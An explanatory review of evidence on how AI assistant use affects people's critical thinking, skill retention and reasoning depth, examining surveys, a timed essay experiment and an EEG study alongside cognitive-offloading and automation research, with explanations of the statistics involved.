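# How AI Assistance Changes Users' Critical Thinking, Dependence and Depth of Reasoning: Evidence and Models

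## What AI assistance can change in a person's thinking

An AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions and does tasks on request. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Much of what they use it for is mental work, such as drafting, calculating, summarising and finding flaws in arguments. Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists have begun to study how this affects users, including whether they check less, reason less, learn less, or struggle more without the assistant.

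A student has twenty algebra problems due on Friday. Last month, a similar set took her two hours and she got thirteen right. This week she works with an AI assistant, finishes in forty minutes and gets nineteen right. In June she will take a closed-book exam on the same material.

Her nineteen correct answers measure her assisted performance, meaning how well she does while the assistant is available. The exam measures her unaided performance, meaning how well she does comparable work without it. Her teacher sees both results but doesn't see how much of the homework she worked out herself. She may have copied every line, or she may have tried each problem first and asked for help only where she got stuck, and the homework would look the same. Nobody directly observes what she learned, either. The exam is imperfect evidence of that, since a student can know a method and still score badly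 because she is tired or gives up at the first hard question.

A student's effort, the quality of her work and her skill can change independently when she uses AI. If the assistant only copies out equations for her, she puts in less effort and loses nothing that an algebra exam would test. If it supplies the reasoning, her homework improves but her algebra does not. *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026) reports several studies in which students with general-purpose chatbots produced better work than their peers, then lost the advantage or fell behind in exams without the tools. In one experiment that the OECD cites, maths performance was about 48% higher with the tools and 17% lower once they were removed (Tremolada, *Ai goes into the classroom and makes maths grades soar*). According to the OECD, tools designed for teaching tend to do better, so using AI does not always lead to this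 result.

### Cognitive offloading

Typing a question to an AI assistant is a form of cognitive offloading, a term psychologists used well before chatbots. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define it as doing something physical that changes a task's "information processing requirements" so that it demands less of the mind. Their everyday examples are tilting your head to look at a rotated picture, which saves you from rotating it mentally, and setting a phone to remind you of an appointment. Using a calculator, search engine or satellite navigation also fits the definition. An assistant differs mainly in the range of mental work it can take over, which includes making decisions that a person setting a reminder has already made.

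Offloading is often the right thing to do. In a laboratory task described in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022), participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but must remember to drag certain circles to a different edge when their turn comes. From memory alone, they typically get 50–60% of these circles right. If they set a reminder by moving the circle next to its proper edge in advance, they get 90–100% right.

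The researchers then made circles remembered with a reminder worth fewer points. Suppose a participant remembers 55% of the circles unaided and all of them with reminders. If a circle earns 10 points from memory and 5 with a reminder, relying on memory is better because it earns an average of 5.5 points per circle. If a circle earns 6 points with a reminder, using reminders is better. Each participant's best strategy depends on their own accuracy, and experimenters can compare it with the participant's actual choices. People set more reminders than they should. Their choices depend on what they believe about their memory as well as how good it is. In one experiment, participants' confidence predicted how often they set reminders even though it was unrelated to their actual accuracy. People who underrate their own ability will hand over work they could have done well.

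The points in this task reward only the immediate score, which is reasonable because people don't need to be good at remembering circles. Homework, by contrast, is set for the practice, and the student's answers have no value in themselves. Offloading that is optimal for completing a task can therefore harm the person's later ability. Engineers encountered this problem in factories decades before teachers saw it in essays.

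### The automation paradox

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines process plants and flight decks where a machine handled routine control and a human stood by for emergencies. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Mental skills fade too, because people retrieve knowledge easily only if they retrieve it often, and they develop this sort of knowledge only through use and feedback on the results. Operators also need more than ordinary skill to take over, because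 something has already gone wrong by then. The more reliable the system, the less often they have to take over and the less practice they get. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training their operators.

Monitoring the machine closely does not solve the problem. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The operator is also supposed to judge whether the machine's decisions are right, even though the plant installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator.

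Bainbridge drew on other researchers' studies and did not estimate how fast a mental skill fades, so the argument establishes a mechanism but not the size of its effect. The paradox also applies only where the machine still gets some cases wrong and a person has to deal with them. AI assistants meet those conditions in much of their present use. Their errors are also harder to notice, because a failing plant usually sets off an alarm, while an assistant's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. The United Nations panel notes that users often take confident language as a sign of reliability.

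The remedies Bainbridge considered included a short period of manual control in every shift and regular practice on simulators. Some operators chose manual control themselves, which shows that people do not always choose the least effort, even when automation makes it possible. At one automated plant, managers had to be present throughout the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge connected this with the value people place on skill, including the assurance of knowing that they can take over.

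### Four changes that look alike

Suppose the student does badly in June. The claim that AI weakened her thinking could describe at least four different events, which call for different remedies.

She may have lost a skill she once had, which researchers call deskilling. To show this, a study must test her without the assistant both before she starts using it and afterwards. It must also include similar students who kept practising by hand, because everyone forgets some algebra between March and June. If she has lost the skill, she should still do worse when she has every reason to try, and she should regain it fairly quickly with practice, because relearning usually takes less time than learning.

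She may instead never have acquired the skill. In that case, a before-and-after test shows no fall, and may even show a modest gain. The loss is visible only when she is compared with students who took the same course without the assistant and gained more. Bainbridge had already noticed this difference in the automated systems of the time, which depended on the skills of the former manual operators who now supervised them. Later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. An organisation might see no harm for years, until the people who learned the old way retire.

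She may instead still have the ability but have become less willing to use it. She leaves blanks, skips hard questions early and spends little time on the ones she gets wrong. Her accuracy on the questions she attempts may look normal, but it overstates her ability if she attempts only the easy ones, so a fair comparison uses the same questions for everyone. The direct test is to give her a stronger reason to try, such as paying for correct answers or requiring a serious attempt at each problem. If her score then recovers, the earlier drop came from reduced persistence.

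Finally, she may be using the assistant only to save effort, and still work as hard and as well as ever without it. Her June mark would then need some other explanation. The circle-dragging task can distinguish this case because participants must rely on memory on some trials, must use reminders on others, and can choose on the rest. The compulsory memory trials measure ability and the free trials measure preference, so a low rate of unaided work on the free trials is no evidence of a poor memory. The preference can also become a habit. *Get the unbalance right*, a recent paper on how offloading carries over from one task to the next, describes a perseveration effect, in which people offload more if earlier tasks allowed them to.

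Saving effort now can lead to a lost skill later because people practise less, which makes it more important to know which of the four changes a study has measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), prepared with help from more than a hundred experts, cites a study of clinicians who look for tumours. Three months after AI support was introduced, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by about 6%. The clinicians already had the skill, so the drop wasn't a failure to acquire it, and they were working without AI, so they weren't handing the task to it. They may have lost some of their skill, or they may have become used to looking less carefully, but the drop alone isn't enough to determine which.

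### How the studies separate cause from coincidence

The clinician result compares one period with a later one. The mix of patients, the workload or other things could have changed over those three months, and any of them might have affected the detection rate. A control group of similar clinicians working without the AI over the same period would show how much of the drop would have happened anyway.

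Bengio and colleagues also cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a scale of critical-thinking behaviour. This is a correlation, meaning that two measurements tend to rise and fall together or, as here, move in opposite directions. The statistic r measures correlation on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. AI use may weaken people's thinking, but the correlation could equally arise because people who dislike analysis use AI more often, or because a third factor, such as age or a heavy workload, affects both. Participants also rated their own behaviour, so their scores reflect how they see themselves as much as how they think.

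A randomised experiment removes most of these alternatives. Researchers assign people to conditions at random, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance, including differences in traits nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the treatment is the cause. In one such experiment in the same report, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the errors when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The finding about attitude is weaker evidence of a cause, because researchers can randomly assign extra effort but not the attitudes people already hold. The link with attitude therefore remains a correlation, even within an experiment.

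Studies measure their outcomes on different scales, so researchers need a common unit for the size of a difference. They take it from the spread of the scores. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. (To compute it, square each score's distance from the average, take the mean of the squares, and then the square root.) In a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Cohen's d, which takes its name from the statistician Jacob Cohen, divides the gap between two groups by that spread:

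d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose students who practised alone average 70 in the exam, students who practised with an assistant average 64, and the standard deviation is 12. Cohen's d is then (70 − 64) ÷ 12, or 0.5, and the average student who practised alone would outscore about 69% of the assistant group. As a rough convention, Cohen called 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But a small effect on a skill that people use every day may matter more than a large effect on a laboratory puzzle.

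An estimate of d also has a margin of error, which is wide in small studies. With fifty students in each group, the margin is about 0.4 either way, so a measured effect of 0.5 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Researchers cannot reliably distinguish a small effect from no effect with an experiment of that size.

### How institutions judge the evidence

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Bengio and colleagues write that relying on AI for mental tasks may harm critical thinking and memory in some contexts, but that offloading these tasks can also free mental resources and make people more efficient. They call research on the link between AI use, offloading and critical thinking "nascent" and ask for further studies to support the early findings. They treat the idea that weakened individual judgement might add up to harm across institutions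 and societies as highly speculative.

The United Nations panel, whose first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), reached a similar position in July. In its view, the evidence on human autonomy is still emerging and consists of snapshots, such as case studies and engagement figures, and how effects build up over time is still unknown. The OECD is more definite, but about the narrower claim that doing a task well with AI does not by itself produce learning.

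The broader assessments may be cautious because the evidence is limited. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, gathered 584 empirical papers from searches that ran to August 2025. Only 21 dealt with AI. Those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-reports, and almost all studied adults or university students. Most of the 584 papers were one-time studies of around a hundred people. The review also searched only for harms and did not grade the quality of individual papers, so it can show which harms researchers have proposed or reported, but not whether digital tools help or hurt on balance. Researchers have since published newer experiments.

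Bengio and colleagues point out that when people change how they work after a new tool arrives, the change may be a short adjustment or the start of something lasting, and the two look the same in the first weeks. They consider this especially pressing in education, where early encounters with AI may shape how children's skills and habits develop. Larger samples would not solve the problem. To tell the two apart, researchers have to test the same people repeatedly over months, with and without the assistant, and few have done so.

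## How critical thinking is measured and what the measures show

Critical thinking is the ability to analyse, evaluate and combine information, some of it conflicting, to reach a reasoned judgement. Suppose a company that polluted a town's water offers to pay the town council to drop all lawsuits against it. A councillor who thinks critically works out what a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs means for the town's budget. She notices who wrote each document and what they stand to gain. She then weighs the health risks against the money and can explain her decision, including the points against it.

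Intelligence helps with critical thinking but is not the same thing. Intelligence tests often use abstract puzzles, such as completing a pattern, in which people have no stake in which answer is right. A clever councillor may use her intelligence to defend the side she already favours. Psychologists call this myside bias, and Keith Stanovich and Richard West found in 2007 that it was independent of cognitive ability.

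Knowledge is also different from critical thinking. A chemist on the council would know more about the pollutant but could still trust the wrong person about the costs. Evaluating a claim does require understanding it, though, so a test that doesn't supply the facts partly measures who already knew them.

Effort is the easiest to confuse with critical thinking, because critical thinking usually takes effort. But a councillor can spend a weekend collecting arguments for one side without thinking critically about them. Conversely, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* that a worker who uses an assistant's text unchanged may have judged it carefully before deciding not to edit it. Recordings of brain activity during essay writing are evidence about effort and do not show whether the writer's judgement was sound.

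### Tests, self-ratings and written decisions

Standardised tests pose short problems with answers fixed in advance. The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal presents a passage and asks multiple-choice questions about what follows from it, what it assumes or where its logic fails. An item in this style might state that hospital admissions rose in the year after a factory opened, and ask whether it follows that the factory made people ill. The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment adds questions that people answer in their own words. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026; LLM stands for large language model) gives an example in which someone reads about a new medication and has to identify the flaw in the reasoning.

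A test question that asks people to find a flaw reveals that there is one. An AI assistant's wrong answer comes with no such warning, and a person who can find a flaw when asked may never look for one without being asked. These tests also favour clear-cut logic and rarely require anyone to compare several sources that disagree.

Self-report scales ask people to rate themselves. One item on the Critical Thinking Self-Assessment Scale reads, "I examine the logical strength of the underlying reason in an argument." Such scales are cheap to administer and cover everyday habits that a single test would miss. But they work only if people know how they think, and people often misjudge their own performance. Two people who check sources equally often may also rate themselves differently because one has a stricter idea of what counts as checking.

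Performance assessments give people a realistic decision, a set of documents of mixed quality and a blank page. The International Performance Assessment of Learning, or iPAL, is a framework for building such tasks, and the polluted town comes from one of them. The participant plays a council member and receives seven documents:

- a map of the contaminated area
- a leaked company estimate of the clean-up costs
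- a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity
- a newspaper report of a stormy public meeting
- a campaign group's pamphlet against the offer
- a trade union's resolution in favour of it
- an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday

The interview has no bearing on the decision, but nobody tells the participant that.

The scoring starts from a list of every valid argument that the documents support. An essay gains a point for each of these arguments, each explicit reference to a document and each explicit judgement of a source's trustworthiness. It loses a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument:

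essay score = arguments + references + trustworthiness judgements − fabrications − writing errors − repetitions

Suppose an essay makes four valid arguments against the offer and one in favour, refers to two documents, questions the reliability of one and contains one writing error. It scores 5 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 7. A separate myside bias score is the difference between the number of arguments on each side, which is 3 here. Neither score depends on whether the essay accepts or refuses the offer, since a reasonable person could do either.

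People trained in critical thinking do better on iPAL tasks than people without training, as expected if the tasks measure critical thinking. But scoring by counting arguments favours thoroughness over judgement. A participant who rightly rejects a weak argument gets no credit for doing so, and a spelling mistake lowers the score as much as an invented fact. A single scenario also covers only one kind of problem, and skill at weighing up a pollution settlement may not carry over to debugging code.

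When participants have an AI assistant, the essay score measures their assisted performance, because an argument earns a point whether the participant thought of it or the assistant supplied it. To find out what participants learned, researchers need a separate measure, such as a memory test given after the assistant is removed.

### Do heavier users think less critically?

Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people for *AI Tools in Society*, the study that Bengio and colleagues cite, and found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Gerlich advertised the study on social media and recruited the participants in the United Kingdom. They answered 23 questions, mostly on six-point scales, about themselves, their use of AI tools, their cognitive offloading and their critical thinking. Fifty also gave interviews. Participants aged 17 to 25 used the tools most and scored lowest,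 while those over 45 used them less and scored higher.

The survey's critical thinking scores come from a self-assessment scale, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says. The Decoder's *Frequent AI use linked to lower critical thinking scores, research shows* attributes them to the standardised Halpern test. Gerlich's text does name that test as the measure, which explains the press accounts, but the questionnaire printed at the end of the paper contains no test problems. Its eight questions on critical thinking are all self-ratings with no right answers. One is "How often do you critically evaluate the sources of information you encounter?" Another asks how confident people are that they can tell fake news from legitimate news.

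Gerlich's later *Correction* (2025) did not clear this up. It replaced a table that had duplicated another one but did not mention the Halpern test. The new table covers "deep thinking activities", measured by a single question about how often people do things like read books, solve puzzles or debate. Its figures for the effect of education are the same as those in the table for critical thinking scores. Two different outcomes are very unlikely to produce identical figures, so at least one of the tables probably still describes the wrong outcome.

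The size of the correlation is also uncertain. One table in the paper puts the correlation between AI use and critical thinking at r = −0.68, and another puts it at r = −0.49. Gerlich's regression, a calculation that predicts the critical thinking score from several factors at once, supports the weaker figure. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so −0.68 would mean that AI use alone accounts for 46% of the variation in critical thinking, and −0.49 would mean 24%. The regression contains AI use and seven other terms, which together account for 24.4%. Adding terms can't reduce that share, so −0.68 must be wrong if both calculations use the same score.

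A correlation of −0.49 would still be substantial for a survey, but part of it may come from the wording of the questions. Four of the eight critical thinking questions mention AI, for example by asking whether people question the assumptions behind the answers they get from AI tools. Someone who distrusts AI will score well on those questions and will probably use AI less, regardless of how well they reason in general.

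Gerlich's explanation for the pattern is that people who use AI offload more of their thinking and so practise it less. To test this, Gerlich ran a mediation analysis, which splits the relation between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that doesn't. The indirect part is the link from AI use to offloading multiplied by the link from offloading to critical thinking. The direct part is the relation that remains among people who offload equally:

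total (−0.42) = indirect, through offloading (−0.25) + direct (−0.17)

On these figures, offloading accounts for about 60% of the relation. But the offloading questions cover search engines, phone reminders and dependence on digital devices, and none mentions AI, so they may simply identify people who use a lot of technology.

The survey is also cross-sectional, meaning that everyone answered once, so it cannot show which change came first. The mediation analysis does not solve this problem, because it assumes an order (AI use, then offloading, then critical thinking). The same answers would produce an indirect effect even if the true order were the reverse.

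Age alone could produce a pattern like this. If students averaged 5 for AI use and 3 for critical thinking, and their parents averaged 2 and 5, a sample combining the two generations would show a strong negative correlation. This would happen even if heavy and light users within each generation scored the same for critical thinking and AI had changed nobody's thinking. Gerlich's published regression includes education but not age. The sample is also unusual because 48.5% of the participants reported having a doctorate.

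In the interviews, one participant said, "It's like I'm losing my ability to think critically." Such impressions are a reason to investigate, but people can't compare how they think now with how they would have thought without AI.

### When workers say they thought critically

Lee and colleagues asked about particular tasks instead of general habits. They surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks they had used it for, such as drafting emails, writing code or looking up regulations.

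For each task, participants answered yes or no to whether they had "enacted" critical thinking, and explained why. The researchers used "enacted" to mean actions that show critical thinking, because people find it hard to observe and report the thinking itself. They gave participants examples beforehand, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code. Participants said yes for 555 of the tasks, or 59%.

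People who answered yes could have done very different amounts of thinking. A nurse compared an AI-written leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics with her hospital's guidelines. A teacher noticed that an AI-generated picture about hand washing had no soap dispensers, and changed the prompt. The survey counts both as critical thinking and does not measure how well anyone did it.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it themselves and that they could evaluate the result. Each extra point of confidence in the AI went with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If someone has a 60% chance of saying yes, the odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Halving them gives 0.75, which corresponds to a chance of about 43%. (The coefficient in the study is −0.69 on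 a logarithmic scale, and e to the power −0.69 is 0.50.)

By contrast, people with more self-confidence were more likely to report thinking critically. Each extra point of self-confidence was associated with about 30% higher odds of reporting it, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output with about 36% higher odds. People who generally reflect more on their work also reported more critical thinking. Overall trust in generative AI had no detectable association with critical thinking, perhaps because the ratings for each task already captured what mattered.

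Lee and colleagues do not claim that confidence in AI causes people to think less critically. Confidence may lead people to skip checks, but it may also result from earlier checks that found nothing wrong. Easy tasks could also explain the relation, because people reasonably trust the AI more with them and have less to think about. The participants' explanations support more than one account: 83 people mentioned trusting the AI or relying on it, 55 described tasks as trivial, 44 said they lacked time, and 58 found it difficult to inspect the output, often because they did not know the subject well enough.

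The survey also asked whether AI changed the effort involved in the six mental activities of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that runs from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. Participants reported less effort with AI in most answers, from 55% of those about evaluation to 79% of those about comprehension. This could mean that they thought just as well with less strain, that they left the thinking to the AI or that they did less of it overall. The researchers noticed that some participants confused a task becoming easier with critical thinking becoming easier. Since the yes-or-no question covered only tasks done with AI, it cannot show whether the same people think more critically without AI.

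### Ten minutes or thirty

Zhi and colleagues measured performance directly by giving the polluted-town task to 393 adults in the United States. They registered their analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick the most striking analysis afterwards. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In an earlier trial without a time limit, people had taken 20 minutes on average, so the 10-minute group was short of time and the 30-minute group had plenty.

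Within each time limit, the researchers randomly assigned participants to have an AI assistant throughout, only for the first third of the time, only for the last third, or not at all. That made eight groups of 39 to 52 people. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had all seven documents loaded. In their trials, the researchers found no case in which it misrepresented a document, so any harm it did probably came from something other than false information.

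A language model graded the essays with the point system described above. One of the researchers graded 100 of them by hand and agreed with the model about 95% of the time on whether a given argument was present. After writing, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could from memory, for one point each.

| Access to the assistant | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall score, 10 minutes | Recall score, 30 minutes |
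|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the assistant from the start wrote higher-scoring essays when the time limit was 10 minutes, but people who began on their own scored higher when it was 30. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of access depended on the time limit. If access had the same effect at both time limits, a pattern at least this strong would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments (p < 0.001).

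Comparisons between individual groups are less certain. At 10 minutes, both groups with access from the start reliably beat the group that got it late, but neither reliably beat the group with no assistant. At 30 minutes, no two groups differed reliably in essay scores, and the paper describes the disadvantage of early access there as a trend.

The paper does not report Cohen's d, but its standard errors imply that essay scores had a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Compared with participants who never had the assistant, those who had it for the first third of the time scored about 0.36 standard deviations higher at 10 minutes and about 0.42 lower at 30. Those who had it throughout scored about 0.25 higher at 10 minutes and about 0.36 lower at 30. These are small to medium effects, and with groups of this size each has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way. Combining groups gives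 a more precise estimate. At 30 minutes, the two groups that started with the assistant averaged 4.6 and the two that started alone averaged 5.8, a gap of 1.2 points with a margin of error of about 0.8. This was not one of the researchers' planned pairwise comparisons, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

The extra 20 minutes raised essay scores by 3.9 points for people who got the assistant late, 3.0 for people who never had it, and 1.2 for people who had it throughout. Those who had it for the first third gained 0.7, too little to distinguish from chance. At the longer time limit, the people who had the assistant early and those who got it late used it for the same length of time and worked alone for 20 minutes, so the two groups differed only in the order.

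Zhi and colleagues suggest that the assistant's first answers anchored people to the ideas and documents they met at the start. The computer logs fit this explanation. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people who began alone added about two valid arguments that the assistant had not given them, while people who began with the assistant added almost none. At the longer limit, participants with constant access opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for those with no assistant. At most 15% of people in any group pasted text, and many who had the assistant from the start said they used it to summarise or clarify the documents. This evidence does not prove anchoring, because people may also have stopped looking for arguments once they thought they had enough.

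The memory results at 30 minutes are clearer than the essay results. People with no assistance scored 2.99 out of 7, and people with constant access scored 2.03, a reliable difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. People with constant access were also worse at judging which documents were trustworthy, with 34% correct against 44%, though the researchers advise caution about that result. The timing of access made no difference to scores on a test of factual comprehension.

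At 30 minutes, people who got the assistant at the end made about as many arguments as people without one, but had a lower myside bias score (3.42 versus 4.41). Eight of the 48 people in this late-access group had argued only against the company's offer until they got the assistant, then added about two arguments for the offer, all of which also appeared in the assistant's answers. At 10 minutes, late access came too late to be useful, and 38% of that group reported using the assistant little or not at all.

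These results come from one task in one sitting, with paid participants who had no stake in the outcome. A current model might find more of the arguments than GPT-4o did, which could raise the assisted scores at both time limits.

### What a questionnaire can miss

At the end, participants rated their own critical thinking on questions adapted from the Critical Thinking Self-Assessment Scale. The ratings did not differ reliably between the four access conditions, though people who had 30 minutes rated themselves somewhat higher than people who had 10. If Zhi and colleagues had relied on the questionnaire alone, they would have concluded that the timing of access made no difference.

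Some of this was to be expected, because a statement like "I examine the logical strength of the underlying reason in an argument" describes a general habit, and half an hour with a chatbot gives people little reason to change their view of their habits. Questions about the essay they had just written might have detected more. The result also concerns group averages, so it doesn't show how well a person's rating predicts their essay.

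It does weaken the case for reading the surveys as measurements of ability. Gerlich's scores are self-ratings, and so are the yes-or-no answers that Lee and colleagues collected. If self-ratings can miss a difference that shows up in people's work, a survey that finds no harm is weak reassurance. Self-ratings can also overstate harm. Several of Gerlich's interviewees worried that AI was eroding their thinking, and people with that worry may rate themselves lower whether or not it is true. Surveys are more informative about things people can report directly, such as time pressure. One sales representative in Lee and colleagues' study had a daily quota and little time to think about what the AI had written.

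Surveys about AI use in general have another weakness, which better questions about critical thinking would not fix. A questionnaire that asks how often someone uses AI, but not how long they had for the work or when they turned to the assistant, combines hurried and unhurried tasks. This can hide the effect of early access, which seems to help people in a hurry and hold back people who have time. Averaged over the two time limits, people who had the assistant first scored 4.2 for their essays, nearly the same as the 4.3 scored by people who never had it.

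## Depth of reasoning during assisted work

Reasoning depth is how much of a task's analysis, inference and checking the person does. A good essay may contain a lot of its writer's own reasoning or almost none. Researchers can't observe reasoning depth directly, so they infer it from the traces the work leaves.

The simplest measure of reasoning depth is time on task, but it doesn't separate time spent weighing an objection from time spent on formatting. Logs of the sources people open are a closer measure of checking, although people can open a page without reading it. The number and variety of arguments measure reasoning more closely still, provided researchers can separate the writer's arguments from the assistant's, as Zhi and colleagues did with their computer logs. If people can recall their own text afterwards, they must have paid it some attention. Brain recordings cover the whole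 task without interrupting it, but the same signal can accompany many kinds of mental work.

If all these traces are weak, the person probably thought little during the task. But low engagement in a task is different from a reduced capacity for engagement, as noted on the medical website Peter Attia MD.

### Three essays in four months

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. They recruited 60 adults from five universities around Boston and reported on 54 of them, randomly assigned to three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT (GPT-4o), another could use any website but no AI, and the third could use no tools.

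In each of three sessions, participants chose one of three questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, and had 20 minutes to write an essay. One question was "Does true loyalty require unconditional support?" An interviewer then asked them to quote a sentence from their essay without looking and to say how much of the essay was their own work. The study took four months because of scheduling, but each person spent only an hour writing in these three sessions.

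| Participants out of 18 | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no correct quotation, session 1 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Gave no correct quotation, session 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gave no correct quotation, session 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claimed the essay as fully theirs, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Claimed the essay as fully theirs, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Claimed the essay as fully theirs, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

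The result in the first row made the headlines, but the next two rows affect how it should be interpreted. From the second session on, participants knew that the interviewer would ask for a quotation, and most of the ChatGPT group could give one. One of them complained that "long sentences make it hard to memorize", which suggests that some were preparing for the question. In the third session, six people in the ChatGPT group failed to give a quotation, compared with two in each of the other groups. A difference at least that large between two groups of 18 would arise by chance about 23% of the time.

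People remember words they have composed better than words they have only read, so the quotation test partly measures who wrote the sentences and is weaker evidence of who worked out the argument. The interviewer also asked participants to summarise their main points, which is a closer measure of reasoning depth. But Kosmyna and colleagues did not report the results for that question, as Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*.

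The ownership answers are also more mixed than the usual summary that ChatGPT users felt the least ownership. In the first session, more people in the ChatGPT group than in the search group said their essay was fully their own, although three ChatGPT users claimed none of theirs. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret the ChatGPT group's answers as showing a weaker sense of "cognitive agency". But the answers may just be accurate, since someone who pasted in half an essay is right to claim only half of it.

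Essays within the ChatGPT group tended to resemble one another, and teachers who did not know which group each writer was in noticed that many essays shared a structure. The researchers also measured how much each essay differed from one written entirely by another language model. On average, essays written without tools differed from it about as much as the ChatGPT group's did, and the search group's differed most.

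### What EEG connectivity measures

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records tiny voltage changes at the scalp. The participants' headsets had 32 electrodes. To estimate connectivity, Kosmyna and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the signals at all the electrodes from the signals a moment earlier:

X(t) = A₁X(t−1) + A₂X(t−2) + … + AₚX(t−p) + E(t)

Here X(t) is the list of 32 signals at time t, each A is a 32 × 32 table of weights, and E(t) is the prediction error. The number of earlier moments, p, was usually about five. If earlier activity at one electrode helps to predict later activity at another, this counts as a connection from the first to the second. The researchers calculated the strength of each connection in separate frequency bands, such as theta (4–8 cycles per second) and alpha (8–12). They then reduced that strength where the other electrodes could account for the relation.

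Connectivity here is a statistical relation between signals at the scalp. It doesn't measure the brain's physical wiring and can't show what anyone is thinking about.

In the alpha band, 79 connections were significantly stronger in the group without tools, and 42 were stronger in the ChatGPT group. In delta, the slowest band, the counts were 78 and 31. Kosmyna and colleagues conclude that connectivity fell as outside support increased, with the search group in between. But in their theta-band data, the ChatGPT group's total connectivity was higher than the search group's (0.920 against 0.826).

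The groups also did different tasks, with some reading and editing a chatbot's text and others composing from memory. The neuroscientist Cindy Nebel notes in Learning & the Brain's *The Neuroscience Trap* that different tasks use different brain areas. More connectivity is also not necessarily better. Kosmyna explained in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025) that greater brain activity may indicate deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload.

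The same ambiguity affects how Kosmyna and colleagues interpret their results. They attributed the ChatGPT group's falling connectivity from session to session to the brain becoming more efficient with practice, but when former ChatGPT users later showed less connectivity than practised unaided writers, they called it under-engagement. Either explanation could be right, but the EEG data alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

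### The fourth essay

Eighteen participants came back for an optional fourth session, nine from the ChatGPT group and nine from the group without tools. The researchers swapped the two groups' conditions without warning and asked each participant to write again on one of their three earlier topics.

This session is the main basis for "cognitive debt", the study's term for the later harm of avoiding mental effort now. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 to describe the future burden of releasing immature code. To show a cognitive debt, the researchers needed evidence that former ChatGPT users did worse on their own than they would have done without the earlier help.

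The connectivity results do not settle this. When the former ChatGPT users wrote without tools for the first time in the study, they had stronger connectivity than the unaided group had shown in its first session. In the alpha and beta bands, they did not reach the levels that the unaided group had reached with practice. But they were also revisiting a topic, while the unaided group's earlier essays had all been on new ones. Adam Green, a cognitive neuroscientist quoted by Scientific American, notes that rewriting may draw on different mental resources. A comparison with people who wrote on a repeated topic without changing tools would help, but the study had no such group.

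The quotation results are worse because the paper contradicts itself about which group struggled. Seven of the nine people in one group could not quote their essay, compared with one of nine in the other. The results section identifies the group that struggled as the one using ChatGPT in that session, but the discussion identifies it as the one that had used ChatGPT previously and was now writing alone. If the results section is right, people had trouble quoting text that ChatGPT had just helped them write, and the former users recovered as soon as they wrote for themselves. If the discussion is right, earlier ChatGPT use had a lasting effect. The argument for cognitive debt depends heavily on which version is correct. Stanković and colleagues also noticed the contradiction.

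All nine people who had written their first three essays unaided recognised all three topics, but only three of the nine former ChatGPT users did. Even with groups this small, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This suggests that the ChatGPT users had engaged less with their earlier essays, but it is not evidence that they had become worse at writing new ones.

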